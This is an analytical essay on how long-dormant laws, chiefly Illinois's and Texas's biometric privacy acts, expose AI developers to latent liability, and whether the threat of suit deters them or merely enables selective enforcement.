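# Dormant Statutes, Latent Liability and the Behavior of AI Developers

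## What makes a statute dormant, and how latent liability is supposed to work

A dormant statute is a law still in force that officials and private plaintiffs have seldom enforced, or have never enforced against the kind of conduct now at issue. American legislatures rarely repeal old laws, so there are many dormant statutes. Over the past decade or so, plaintiffs' lawyers and state attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers, elected in most states) have used several against companies that build artificial intelligence. The main ones are the Illinois and Texas laws on biometric data, wiretap laws written for telephones, the federal hacking law of 1986, and the general bans on "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The federal government has also used a procurement power against the AI developer Anthropic. The legislators who passed these laws did not have AI developers in mind.

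Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that general-purpose law, most of it older than the technology, is ready for AI and that special AI statutes would mostly do harm. Whether old law is enough depends a good deal on what companies do while nobody enforces it. They may take care because somebody could sue later, or they may ignore the law until an official or a lawyer targets one of them.

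### The basic terms, and a Colorado example

In 2005 Colorado amended its Prevention of Telemarketing Fraud Act to forbid knowingly listing a cell phone number in a directory for a commercial purpose without the owner's consent. The provision went essentially unused for nearly two decades, according to Clark Hill's *Privacy Class Actions beyond CIPA* (2026), a note from a law firm that advises businesses. Then plaintiffs' firms noticed it and within a year filed dozens of class actions against people-search sites, data brokers and sellers of sales software.

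Through all that time, companies that sold such listings were accumulating latent liability, which is legal exposure a company has already incurred under existing law but that nobody has yet tried to collect on. Limitation periods, which bar suits over old conduct, reduce the total, but a company adds to it for as long as it continues the practice. The defendants deny that a searchable database is a "directory," but early rulings have mostly gone against them.

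Two features made the provision worth a lawyer's time. It has a private right of action, which lets injured people sue without waiting for the government. It also sets statutory damages, a fixed sum that a defendant owes without proof of loss, of $300 to $500 for a first offense and up to $1,000 for later ones. In the suit against the data broker People Data Labs, the class has an estimated 908,881 members, so at $300 each the company would owe about $273 million for a practice that may not have caused any member a financial loss.

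It will pay far less than that. In June 2026 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to a settlement of about $6.4 million, or $7 per person, which is a little over 2 percent of the lowest figure in the statute. One reason may be that it is unsettled whether Colorado law allows these sums for a whole class at once. Clark Hill reports that a Denver court called the question "a matter of first impression". The amount in a statute is therefore a poor guide to what a defendant will pay, and any estimate of latent liability has to start from the expected payment.

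A civil penalty is a sum per violation that a government collects in a civil suit. The money goes to the state, and one office decides whether to sue. Texas's biometric law works this way, while the Illinois law lets individuals sue. A statute enforced by a single office can go unused for as long as that office has other priorities, but where individuals can sue, one enterprising law firm is enough to start enforcement.

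In *Legal Zero-Days*, Sullivan (2025) compares such statutes to software flaws that nobody knows about until an attacker exploits them. The paper concerns suits over website tracking, which rest on wiretap laws from the 1960s and privacy laws from the days of video rental. In most of these suits, plaintiffs need to show only a technical violation, with no breach or bad intent. Once a claim survives a motion to dismiss, the cost of litigation pushes the defendant to settle, whatever the merits. The comparison is slightly off because a statute, unlike a hidden software flaw, is public from the day it passes. Companies failed to foresee that anybody would bother to use these statutes.

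### Why disuse does not repeal a law

In the United States, with one small exception, a law does not lapse because nobody has enforced it for generations. The leading case is *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1953. Prosecutors had charged a restaurant company with refusing to serve Black customers under two acts that the District's short-lived Legislative Assembly passed in 1872 and 1873. The acts made such a refusal a crime punishable by a $100 fine and the loss of the restaurant's license for a year. The city had licensed restaurants for 75 years without regard to either act, and the federal appeals court held both unenforceable.

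The Supreme Court reversed. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that executive neglect neither modifies nor repeals a law, since "the repeal of laws is as much a legislative function as their enactment". He also considered the hardship to an innocent person caught by a criminal law so long unused that no one knows it exists. In the Court's view, that hardship does not affect the law's validity and is "only an ameliorating factor in enforcement", a reason for leniency. One of the four counts later fell because the appeals court found, in the follow-up opinion hosted by Justia, that the 1873 act had replaced the 1872 act for restaurants. The other three counts, based on a law eighty years old, stood.

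Defendants still have a narrower argument, based on a footnote in *Thompson*. In an earlier case, a federal agency had not asserted a certain power for years, and the justices treated that silence as a sign that Congress never granted it. Douglas distinguished that case because nobody doubted that the 1873 act covered the restaurant's conduct. Long disuse therefore cannot repeal a clear law, but it can sometimes help show that an unclear law never covered the conduct in question, so a company facing a novel claim is better off if the law is unclear.

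The exception is West Virginia, whose courts still apply the Roman doctrine of desuetude, under which long disuse can make a statute void. The modern test comes from Neely (1992), in *Committee on Legal Ethics of the West Virginia State Bar v. Printz*. An oil company's manager had embezzled from it, and the owner's son, a lawyer, offered to forgo criminal charges if the manager paid the money back. A 1923 statute made such a bargain a crime. The last reported prosecution under it dated from 1938. Justice Neely held that a penal statute may become void if three things are true:

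- it forbids only conduct that is wrong because the law says so (*malum prohibitum*), as opposed to conduct wrong in itself (*malum in se*);
- people have violated it openly and pervasively for a long time;
- the authorities have followed a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

The opinion illustrates the first condition with ax murder. Neely wrote that even if no one had been tried under an ax-murder statute since Lizzie Borden, the court would still allow a prosecution today. All three conditions reflect a concern for fair notice and for the unfairness of a forgotten law to "the one person selectively prosecuted under it".

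The same court applied the test again in *State of West Virginia ex rel. Charles Canterbury v. Paul Blake* (2003). A grand jury had indicted a pawnshop operator under a 1981 law that required buyers of precious metals to keep records and report purchases to the police. The county sheriff testified to finding no sign that anyone had ever enforced the law there, and an investigator's survey found no business making the reports. The prosecutor argued that a law barely twenty years old was too new to have fallen into disuse. The court disagreed and barred the trial.

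This doctrine would give an AI company little protection even in West Virginia. It covers penal statutes, and most of the suits against developers are civil. It also requires a policy of nonenforcement, which is hard to find when thousands of private people can each decide whether to sue. Neely added that the legislature can revive any such statute by passing it again.

Disuse can even protect a law from being struck down. In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), which Neely quotes at length, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to rule on Connecticut's ban on contraceptives because the state had almost never prosecuted anyone under it. The Court struck down the ban four years later in another case. A company that wants a court to invalidate an old statute in advance may face the same obstacle, because a court may have no dispute to decide until someone threatens to enforce the law.

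### Unused laws, and laws that are new only to AI

The definition of a dormant statute covers two different situations. One is a statute that goes almost unused, as the Illinois and Texas biometric acts did for years. Illinois passed its act in 2008, but plaintiffs rarely used it until 2015. The Texas attorney general filed the first suit under that state's act in 2022, more than a decade after it passed.

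The hacking and consumer-protection laws have always been in use. Dickinson describes how prosecutors and civil litigants stretched the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act well beyond the break-ins that worried Congress in 1986, until courts recently narrowed it again. State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regularly bring cases over unfair or deceptive practices. *Old Statutes, New Targets* (2026), a survey by the law firm ZwillGen of suits against AI companies, reports that wiretap claims were already common against call-recording systems and tools that replay a visitor's session on a website. Only the defendants and the conduct are new, such as training a model on scraped text or letting a chatbot vendor keep the customer's conversation.

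A developer's lawyers may therefore doubt whether a statute covers the firm's conduct, or whether anyone will sue under it. With a hacking law that has decades of case law, they know that people sue, but not whether a judge will think the law covers scraping for training data. In, say, 2012, the text of the Illinois act was reasonably clear about scans of face geometry, and the doubt was whether anyone would ever file a suit. A court ruling can settle what a statute covers, but the chance of a suit can change suddenly with a new attorney general or one successful class action.

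### How the threat of a suit is supposed to change behavior

The standard account of deterrence begins with Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. Gary Becker, an economist, proposed treating the decision to break a law like any other choice: a person offends if the expected utility of offending is higher than that of spending the same time and resources on something else. If *Y* is the income from the offense, *f* the punishment and *p* the probability of conviction, the expected utility is

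p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

where *U* turns money into satisfaction. Raising either *p* or *f* lowers the total. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product *p* × *f* matters, so a 1 percent chance of a $1 million fine deters exactly as much as a 10 percent chance of a $100,000 one.

Becker concluded from this that if offenders are indifferent to risk, society does best by pushing the probability of conviction toward zero and raising the fine to compensate. Catching people is expensive, while a fine only transfers money. A dormant statute with heavy statutory damages resembles that policy, though nobody designed it that way, because it costs almost nothing to keep on the books and can end in an enormous judgment. But Becker also noted that in estimates for seven kinds of felony, offenders usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the size of the punishment.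 If corporate managers are like that, a remote chance of a huge judgment will influence them less than its expected value suggests.

Adding time gives the version that suits latent liability. A risk-neutral firm complies if

c < p × D / (1 + r)^t

where *c* is the cost of complying, *p* the chance that the firm will have to pay, *D* the sum, *r* the yearly rate at which the firm discounts future money, and *t* the number of years until payment. The right-hand side is the firm's expected liability. Dividing by (1 + r)^t reflects the fact that a dollar due in ten years is worth less than a dollar due today, since the firm can invest it in the meantime.

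In this example, *D* is $1.4 billion, the amount Meta agreed in 2024 to pay Texas over the state's biometric law, and *r* is 10 percent. The probabilities and delays below are invented to show how the formula behaves.

| Chance of having to pay (*p*) | Years until payment (*t*) | Expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13 | about $8 million |
| 2% | 2 | about $23 million |
| 30% | 13 | about $122 million |
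| 30% | 2 | about $347 million |

Suppose that asking users for consent would cost the firm $50 million, mostly because some people would decline. While the law lies unused, with a 2 percent chance of paying in 13 years, the firm saves money by ignoring it. Once there is a 30 percent chance of paying within two years, asking for consent is cheaper. The statute and the sum are the same in both rows, but the higher probability multiplies the discounted expected liability by 15, and the shorter wait multiplies it by a little under 3. A dormant law should therefore deter mostly after someone has sued under it. The first defendant pays for conduct it had little reason to avoid, and its rivals raise their estimates of *p*.

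A firm cannot lose more than it has, so a startup's *D* cannot exceed the value of the company. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), on AI legal services, cites the economist Steven Shavell for the point that parties who cannot pay in full will disregard any liability above their assets, and early-stage AI companies often have few. This limit matters in practice, as when the face-recognition firm Clearview AI, according to ZwillGen, settled biometric claims that threatened to exceed its worth by giving up a stake in itself. The probability may also be lower for harms done by AI than for a missing consent form. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, and that responsibility is spread among developers, application builders, deployers and users. However, Sullivan's point about legal costs means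 that even a weak claim adds something to *D*.

### When nobody knows what the law requires

The formula treats compliance as a yes-or-no choice under a clear rule, but laws against "unfair" practices are vague. John Calfee and Richard Craswell modeled how this vagueness affects a profit-seeking firm, first in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a paper for the FTC's economics bureau, and then in a journal article, *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986). In their model, uncertainty has two opposing effects. The firm might escape liability even if it behaves badly, which is a reason to take less care, but each further precaution also lowers the chance that a court will find against it, which is a reason to take more.

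A hypothetical example shows how uncertain liability can lead a firm to take too much precaution or too little. A firm's product causes $100 million of harm, and there is a 50 percent chance that a court will make the firm pay for all of it, so its expected bill is $50 million. One more precaution would cost $10 million and remove $10 million of harm, which leaves society no better off. If the precaution also cuts the chance of losing in court to 42 percent, the expected bill falls to 42 percent of $90 million, or $37.8 million. The firm saves $12.2 million by spending $10 million, so it will take the precaution, and probably others that cost more than they are worth. If the precaution cuts the chance only to 48 percent, the firm saves just $6.8 million and will not take it. It will probably also skip some cheaper precautions that were worth taking.

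Their equation for this balance is

[1 − F(x\*)] × L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) × L(x\*)

where *x* is how risky the firm's conduct is, *x\** the socially best level, *L* the harm, and *F* the probability that a court holds the firm liable. *L′* and *F′* are the rates at which harm and that probability rise with riskier conduct. If the result is positive, the firm takes too little care, and if it is negative, too much. The old advice to multiply damages by one over the probability of punishment works only when damages cover just the extra harm beyond what the law permits. Where a firm found liable pays for all the harm, Calfee and Craswell showed, the right multiplier is always smaller and can even be less than one.

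Both errors are plausible for AI. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) lists fear of lawsuits and uncertainty about regulation among the reasons organizations decline to build AI systems or abandon them. Dickinson points to compliance officers, who bear personal blame for a violation and so have reason to recommend more caution than the law requires. For the firms in the top row of the table, by contrast, ignoring the law was cheaper.

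Calfee and Craswell's treatment of fixed fines bears most directly on old statutes, since statutory damages do not grow with the harm done to each person. With a fixed fine *K*, the pressure on a firm to be slightly more careful is *K* × *F′*, where *F′* is how much a little more care reduces the chance of liability. If lawyers choose defendants by their number of users, or officials choose them for political reasons, then care barely changes the odds, *F′* is close to zero, and even a ruinous *K* adds very little caution. A large fixed sum can still work well when a firm can take itself out of the statute's reach altogether, for instance by deleting its faceprints.

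### Two hypotheses

The deterrence hypothesis holds that latent liability makes developers more careful. If so, firms should change risky practices before anyone sues them, for example by asking for consent or dropping a data source. They should do this soon after a statute passes, or at the latest when a case against a competitor survives its first motions. The changes should also be limited to places where the law applies. A company that turns off face recognition in Illinois but not in Ohio is responding to a statute, while one that turns it off everywhere after a week of bad headlines may be responding to the publicity.

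The selective-enforcement hypothesis holds that broad old laws mainly let officials and plaintiffs' lawyers choose whom to punish. Robert Jackson, then U.S. attorney general, gave the classic statement of it in a speech. Jackson (1940) observed that no prosecutor can pursue every violation, so prosecutors must choose their cases and can therefore choose their defendants. The danger is that they will "pick people" they want to get and then search the law books, which are full enough to yield a technical violation by almost anyone. Dickinson adds publicity as a less sinister motive, since an ambitious regulator gains more from a headline case against a well-known company than from a dull one that would prevent more harm. Dickinson makes the point against new technology laws, but it applies at least as well to old ones with vague wording. If the hypothesis is right, politics or visibility should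 predict who is targeted, and other companies that did the same thing should go unpunished.

The same suit can often be explained by a desire for publicity or by the harm the company did. Suing the largest company in a market may look like a bid for headlines, but that company has usually affected the most people, and Jackson thought prosecutors should pick the cases where the public harm is "the greatest". Courts set a high bar for defendants who complain of being singled out. A useful test is whether a difference in conduct explains why nobody sued a similar firm.

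How companies try to lower their own risk is another clue. A rational firm spends money on consent forms, testing and better records if care reduces its chance of being sued, but it does better to spend on lobbyists and on staying out of the news if that chance depends on who holds office and whom it has annoyed.

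## Illinois's biometric privacy law and its class actions

Illinois has the longest record of what happens when a dormant statute comes into use. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) passed unanimously and without debate in 2008, and nobody sued under it for seven years. Since 2018, plaintiffs have filed several thousand suits. Most have targeted employers that use fingerprint time clocks and similar devices, but a growing share involve AI products that process faces and voices.

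### What the act requires

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Biometric Information Privacy Act* in 2008. Ferrero's *Identifiable to Whom?*, a comment in the University of Chicago Law Review, traces the act to the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that let shoppers pay by fingerprint. The bankruptcy drew attention to the safety of the fingerprints and financial details the company had stored for thousands of people. The act's stated reason for treating such data differently is that a person can change a stolen Social Security number but not a fingerprint.

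The act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry, but not photographs. Before a company collects any of these identifiers, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long, and obtain a written release. Since 2024, the release can be signed electronically. The company must also publish a retention schedule and destroy the data when it has served its purpose or three years after the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

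The law requires consent to disclose biometric data to anyone else, with a few exceptions such as a warrant. It also forbids selling the data or otherwise profiting from it, with no exception for consent. This could matter to any company that licenses recordings of people for AI training.

Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation may sue. A company owes $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, or actual damages if they are higher, plus the plaintiff's legal fees. A court may also order the company to change its conduct. The act gives the state attorney general no special role. It exempts government agencies, contractors working for state or local government, and financial institutions covered by a federal privacy law.

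A company that deals directly with the people it scans can easily meet most of these requirements with one consent screen and a published policy. A company that scans strangers, whether from photographs online or through a camera on the street, has no practical way to get a signature from each of them, so the act comes close to banning the practice.

### From no suits to thousands

Ferrero dates the first suits to 2015. The judge in one of them, against the photo company Shutterfly, wrote of being unaware of any court that had interpreted the act. The act had allowed private suits and fixed damages since 2008, so those provisions alone cannot explain why plaintiffs began using it when they did. Plaintiffs may have been slow to sue partly because the meaning of "aggrieved" was in doubt. If it required them to show actual loss, few people could sue, because scanning people's faces without asking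 seldom costs them money.

In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019), a case about a theme park that took a teenager's thumbprint for a season pass, the Illinois Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can sue over a violation of the act without showing any further injury. Ferrero cites a count by Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, of 9 cases filed in 2018 and 134 in 2019, and attributes most of the increase to *Rosenbach*.

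The U.S. Constitution requires plaintiffs in federal court to show a concrete injury, but this requirement mostly did not protect defendants. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a violation of the act itself harms a person's privacy. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, reached a similar result in *Bryant v. Compass Group* (2020) and compared taking biometric data without consent to trespass.

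The Illinois Supreme Court then made old violations more expensive with two rulings in February 2023. In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers*, a former employee alleged that the company had collected and shared employees' fingerprints without consent. The company argued for the one-year deadline that Illinois applies to claims such as libel, but the court set the deadline at five years. An employer that scanned 1,000 new hires a year without consent would face claims from about 1,000 of them under a one-year deadline and about 5,000 under a five-year deadline.

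*Cothron v. White Castle*, the other ruling, concerned a worker at the hamburger chain who had to scan a finger to use the company's computer system. White Castle argued that any claim arose at the first scan, which would have meant she sued too late. The court held instead that a new claim arises with every scan and every transmission. The suit could therefore proceed, but an employee who scanned a finger twice a day might also gain two claims a day. White Castle estimated that damages for its workers could exceed $17 billion.

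The justices acknowledged the danger of "annihilative liability". They noted that the act says a winning plaintiff "may" recover the fixed sums, which suggests that judges can award less. They also found nothing in the act to show that legislators wanted to destroy businesses. But they left the problem to the legislature and asked it to clarify its intent.

### The cap and its reach into the past

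According to Ferrero, dozens of attempts to amend the act failed before 2024, and that year's attempt succeeded largely because of alarm about what the two rulings would do to Illinois employers. The amendment, which took effect on August 2, 2024, limits recoveries without changing the duties the act imposes. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits a single violation, for which that person can recover at most once. For disclosures, the limit is one recovery per recipient.

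Legislators did not state whether the cap applied to suits already in court, but the Seventh Circuit held on April 1, 2026 that it does. Brennan (2026) wrote the panel's opinion in *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*, which covered three consolidated appeals. One plaintiff, the truck driver Reginald Clay, had scanned fingerprints about 1,500 times to enter and leave the railroad's facilities. Clay could have claimed $7.5 million at $5,000 a scan, but the cap reduces that to $5,000.

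The court relied on an Illinois rule that an amendment without a stated start date applies to pending cases if it is procedural, and that a change in remedies counts as procedural. The plaintiffs argued that turning thousands of violations into one is as substantive as a change can be, and several trial judges had agreed with them. Chief Judge Brennan pointed out that the legislature had put the new language in the section on damages and left the section on duties alone. *Cothron* had decided when a claim arises, not how much a plaintiff can recover. Since judges could already award less than the full sum, the plaintiffs had never been guaranteed a particular amount.

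The Seventh Circuit was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, and Illinois courts are free to disagree. Even so, Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect the ruling to lower settlement values. The law firm Thompson Coburn, in *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*, advised businesses to redo their estimates of exposure. This advice implies that companies do make such estimates, as the deterrence account assumes. But the ruling also means that a legislature can reduce a liability years after a company has incurred it, and a company that expected this had less reason to take care in the first place.

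### What 100,000 users cost

A photo app with 100,000 users in Illinois might scan the face in every picture without asking. If each user has uploaded 50 pictures of themselves and every scan counts as a violation, there are 5 million violations. If the company also sends each user's face data to two outside firms, such as a cloud provider and a contractor that trains models, the cap allows each user one recovery for the collection and one for each recipient.

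| Rule and conduct | Negligent ($1,000) | Reckless or intentional ($5,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the cap, collection only, every scan counted | $5 billion | $25 billion |
| After the cap, collection only | $100 million | $500 million |
| After the cap, collection and disclosure to two recipients | $300 million | $1.5 billion |

These figures are maximums, since a judge may award less. The amendment divides the total in the first row by 50 because each user appears in 50 pictures. It would have changed nothing if each user had uploaded a single selfie. The cap therefore helps employers most, because they scan a modest number of people thousands of times. It helps much less with a consumer AI product that scans a very large number of people once or twice. A company whose product takes both a faceprint and a voiceprint would presumably still owe damages for each.

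One example is the suit against Apple over face scans in its Photos app. In August, four months after *Clay*, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans* (Young, 2026) put the exposure at up to $32.5 billion, or $5,000 each for 6.5 million people. The Seventh Circuit had just refused to hear Apple's appeal of class certification. In October a federal judge largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial, according to *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans* (Holland, 2026).

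### Facebook and Clearview

The best-known settlement under the act is Facebook's, for $650 million over its facial-scanning technology. A federal judge in California approved it in 2021, and the Ninth Circuit affirmed the approval the next year. Google then settled for $100 million, TikTok for $92 million and Snap for $35 million. Companies usually settle without admitting liability. Ferrero knows of only one case that reached trial, against the railroad BNSF, and the parties settled it afterwards for $75 million.

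Clearview AI had too little money to pay a settlement of that size. The startup copied photographs from public websites, including social media, and used AI to turn each face into a "facial vector", a set of numbers representing its geometry. A customer could upload a picture of an unknown person and get back other pictures of that person, with links to the sites where they appeared. After *The New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, it faced two main sets of claims under the Illinois act, which ended very differently.

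The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued Clearview in an Illinois court and settled in May 2022. The settlement's permanent injunction bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA, and the company had to let Illinois residents opt out. Its customers once included private companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage, but now they are only government agencies and their contractors.

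The first negotiations in the class action against Clearview failed because the company could not make a large payment. The mediator, a retired federal judge, attested that it could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. The parties instead agreed that the class would receive the equivalent of a 23 percent stake if Clearview went public or was sold. Alternatively, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the claim or demand 17 percent of the company's revenue from the date of final approval. Lawyers for the class valued Clearview at about $225 million as of January 2024, which would make the stake worth about $52 million.

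All eight original class representatives refused the Clearview AI settlement, and the lead lawyers replaced them with four others. Biometric Update's *Court rejects deal, reopens Clearview AI lawsuit over biometric data collection* reports that 23 state attorneys general also opposed it. A trial judge approved the settlement anyway in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit vacated the approval on July 13, 2026, so the class's stake no longer stands.

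Hamilton (2026), in *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, explained that the problem with the settlement was that nobody had negotiated only for the class members who would receive the least. The settlement gave ten shares to each member from Illinois, five to each member from California, New York or Virginia, and one to everyone else. Every representative who approved it came from one of those four states.

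Two class members had also objected to the stake itself. Public Citizen, the consumer group that represented them, argued that the stake required people to endorse the activity they had sued over, because they would earn more if Clearview grew. Judge Hamilton did not consider this a reason to reject the settlement, because the likely alternative was bankruptcy, which would have left the class with little or nothing. Hamilton also wrote that the court would not have required an injunction, partly because the ACLU had already won one.

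The ten-to-one ratio roughly indicates how much a specific statute adds to a claim. Outside the four states, the class had little to rely on except unjust enrichment, a common-law claim that a defendant has profited unfairly at someone else's expense. Hamilton called that claim speculative. But nobody has properly negotiated the ratio, so it shows only which claims the lawyers thought were strongest.

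Clearview's history offers little support for deterrence. When the *Times* article appeared, *Rosenbach* was a year old and the Ninth Circuit had let the Facebook suit proceed. Face-search businesses had ample warning, but Clearview had gone ahead with its database, perhaps because it lacked assets. It has since followed the law more closely. Hamilton notes that Clearview extended its opt-out program to other states, or stopped doing business in them, when new biometric privacy laws required it.

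### Suits over AI products

The earlier cases mostly concerned devices such as time clocks that clearly read fingerprints. In suits over AI software, plaintiffs typically allege that a program derived biometric data from an ordinary picture or recording. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *From Timeclocks To AI Notetakers* (2026), a law firm's note for businesses, lists video-conferencing tools, call centers, drive-throughs and automated scoring of job interviews among the targets. It also explains that such suits are hard to end early because outsiders cannot easily see what a model computes. Judges therefore sometimes treat this as a question of fact, and the defendant has to pay for a long case or settle.

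In October 2026 Cesar Padilla, an Illinois resident, sued over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company. MediaPost's *Grok Sued Over Biometric Privacy* (2026) reports Padilla's allegation that Grok captured and kept a faceprint without written consent after Padilla uploaded selfies and asked for edited images, including a professional headshot. The suit is a proposed class action in federal court, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*. The company could easily have asked Padilla, as a user, to sign a release, so it has few excuses if Grok does make faceprints. The case depends on whether editing a selfie involves a "scan of face geometry."

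In a case that has gone further, an Illinois woman accuses Meta of collecting voiceprints from Messenger users. A federal judge in California refused to throw out her claim in June 2026, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026). Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims* reports that the judge found it still open to dispute whether Meta had obtained the recordings in a way that could identify her.

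Plaintiffs in two suits filed in Chicago on October 9, 2026 claim that delivery robots from Coco Robotics and Serve Robotics use cameras and laser sensors to measure the faces and hands of customers collecting their food and of passersby on the sidewalk (Oberoi, *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies of collecting customers' hands and face*). They say that Coco shares the data with OpenAI for training and that Serve licenses its video and sensor data to others who train models. Coco denies that it has collected any biometric data in Chicago. Serve says that it does not use the data to identify individuals and that its systems are not designed to do so.

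In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit by owners of Samsung phones and tablets because they had not plausibly alleged that Samsung has their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. A developer that processes biometric data on the user's device and never receives the result may therefore be outside the act's reach. This design both protects users and reduces the risk of a suit.

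### Does a model that identifies nobody make a biometric identifier?

A face-recognition system converts a picture of a face into an embedding, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers. Its developers train it so that two pictures of the same person give nearly the same list, and the system recognizes people by comparing lists. Other software measures faces and voices for different purposes. A camera filter locates the eyes to place sunglasses over them. A transcription tool may compute a voice embedding only to tell speakers apart, although the same numbers could often be used to recognize a speaker elsewhere.

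The text of the act supports both sides. It defines "biometric information" as information based on an identifier and "used to identify an individual". Its definition of "biometric identifier" is a list that includes fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry, with no mention of identifying anyone. Plaintiffs can argue that the legislature knew how to require identification and chose to do so only for biometric information. Defendants answer that something that cannot identify anyone is not an identifier in any ordinary sense.

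The Ninth Circuit sided with the defendants in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024). Meta had computed a "face signature" of the plaintiff. The court found that it was a string of numbers that could at most reveal age and gender, and held that an identifier must be able to identify. Trial courts have since gone further and dismissed claims where the company that collected the data could not itself put a name to it. Ferrero thinks this goes too far, and argues that the act should apply if anyone could use the data to identify the person. The differences matter most for people who are not a company's customers:

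| What the company has | Any scan counts | Someone could identify the person | The collector itself could identify the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A face signature that reveals only age and gender | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| A detailed face scan of a passer-by, with no name attached | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| A detailed face scan of a logged-in user | Covered | Covered | Covered |

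Ferrero argues for the middle column because a company that does not know whose face it has scanned can pass the scan to a data broker that does. The person then suffers the loss that worried the legislature in 2008, and the collector owes nothing. Under the strictest test, a company could even lower its liability by learning less about the strangers it scans, without scanning fewer of them. The practical argument for that test is that a company cannot ask people for consent if it cannot tell who is in its data, so a broader rule might forbid a robot from using a detailed camera on a public street.

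Image editors are a hard case under any of these tests. To draw Padilla in a suit, a model has to encode enough of the selfie to reproduce a recognizable face, and a plaintiff could argue that this proves the encoding identifies people. But a photograph also preserves a recognizable face, and the act excludes photographs. That exclusion did not protect Facebook or Clearview, which were sued over face scans made from photographs. Both companies used the scans to match faces, however, which an image editor need not do. The answer may depend on what the model computes while producing the image, a factual question that courts usually don't resolve on a motion to dismiss.

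The Illinois Supreme Court could replace the Ninth Circuit's reading with its own, and the legislature could rewrite the definition. Until one of them does, developers of voice and image models face the kind of legal uncertainty that Calfee and Craswell modeled.

### Damages without injury

Business groups object that the act punishes companies out of proportion to any harm. The U.S. and Illinois Chambers of Commerce backed the railroad in *Clay*, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Motion of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* records, and the facts suited their argument. A driver who scans a finger to enter a rail yard knows that the machine is reading it. A missing form does not obviously do the driver $7.5 million in harm, and after *Rosenbach* plaintiffs do not have to prove any harm. Lawyers typically take 20 to 40 percent of a settlement. Almost no case reaches trial, so a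 defendant with a decent argument may never get to test it.

The cap addresses part of this objection, but the fixed sum is still the same for a harmless lapse as for a leaked database. The objection is weaker where the harm is hard to prove or comes late. If criminals use a copied faceprint ten years from now, its owner will probably never learn which company lost it. Requiring proof of loss would leave many such cases without a remedy. The *Bryant* court's comparison with trespass fits here, since a landowner can sue a trespasser who does no damage.

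Defenders of private suits also argue that nobody else would have enforced the act. Ferrero notes that attorneys general have limited resources and pursue only a few of the worst offenders, while private plaintiffs sue companies of every size, even over minor violations. The late start of enforcement in Texas, where only the attorney general can sue, fits that argument. Another Illinois law, the Genetic Information Privacy Act, restricts employers' use of genetic tests. It took effect in 1998 and went almost unused for far longer than BIPA did. In 2023, after lawyers had seen what BIPA could yield, they filed more than fifty suits under the genetic privacy law.

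That is good evidence that private suits can bring a law into use, though both acts also show how long this can take. The right to sue was no use until a few plaintiffs had tested it and a court had ruled that they did not have to prove a loss. Until then, companies had little reason to expect to pay damages.

Private lawyers also spread the risk of being sued differently than an official would. Most defendants have been employers, many of them local businesses whose time clocks threaten privacy much less than a searchable database of faces does. Lawyers needed no political motive to sue them, because employers have payroll lists from which to build a class and records of every scan. Clearview, whose conduct arguably most justifies such a law, has so far paid nothing to the class that sued it. A separate private suit did close its database to private buyers, because it ended in an injunction,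 which did not depend on the company having money.

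## Texas's biometric law and its enforcement by one attorney general

Texas passed a biometric privacy law seven years before Illinois did, with a maximum penalty five times as high, but left it unused for far longer. The Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act (CUBI) has been in force since September 2001. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and none did until February 2022, when Ken Paxton sued Meta. He sued Google eight months later. Meta and Google agreed to pay Texas almost $2.8 billion in total, although part of Google's share settles other claims.

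### What the act requires

CUBI took effect on September 1, 2001, as *An Act relating to collection and use of biometric identifiers*, after the Texas Senate passed it 30 to 0. Many accounts date it to 2009, when the state moved it to its present place in the code. A bill analysis for the Texas House, the House Research Organization's *Regulating the collection and use of biometric identifiers* (2001), lists one witness in favor, from Compaq Computer, and none against. Supporters expected cash machines and online shops to adopt biometric readers within a few years. They worried that people cannot change such identifiers, and that a company could easily capture a voiceprint or a record of face geometry without the person's knowledge. Facebook introduced automatic face recognition ten years after the act.

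The act covers the same body measurements as the Illinois law. Under the current text of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, a company must inform people and get their consent, which need not be in writing, before capturing these measurements for a commercial purpose. It must protect the data with reasonable care and destroy it within a year after the purpose for collecting it ends. If an employer collected the data for security, the law presumes that the purpose ends when the employment does.

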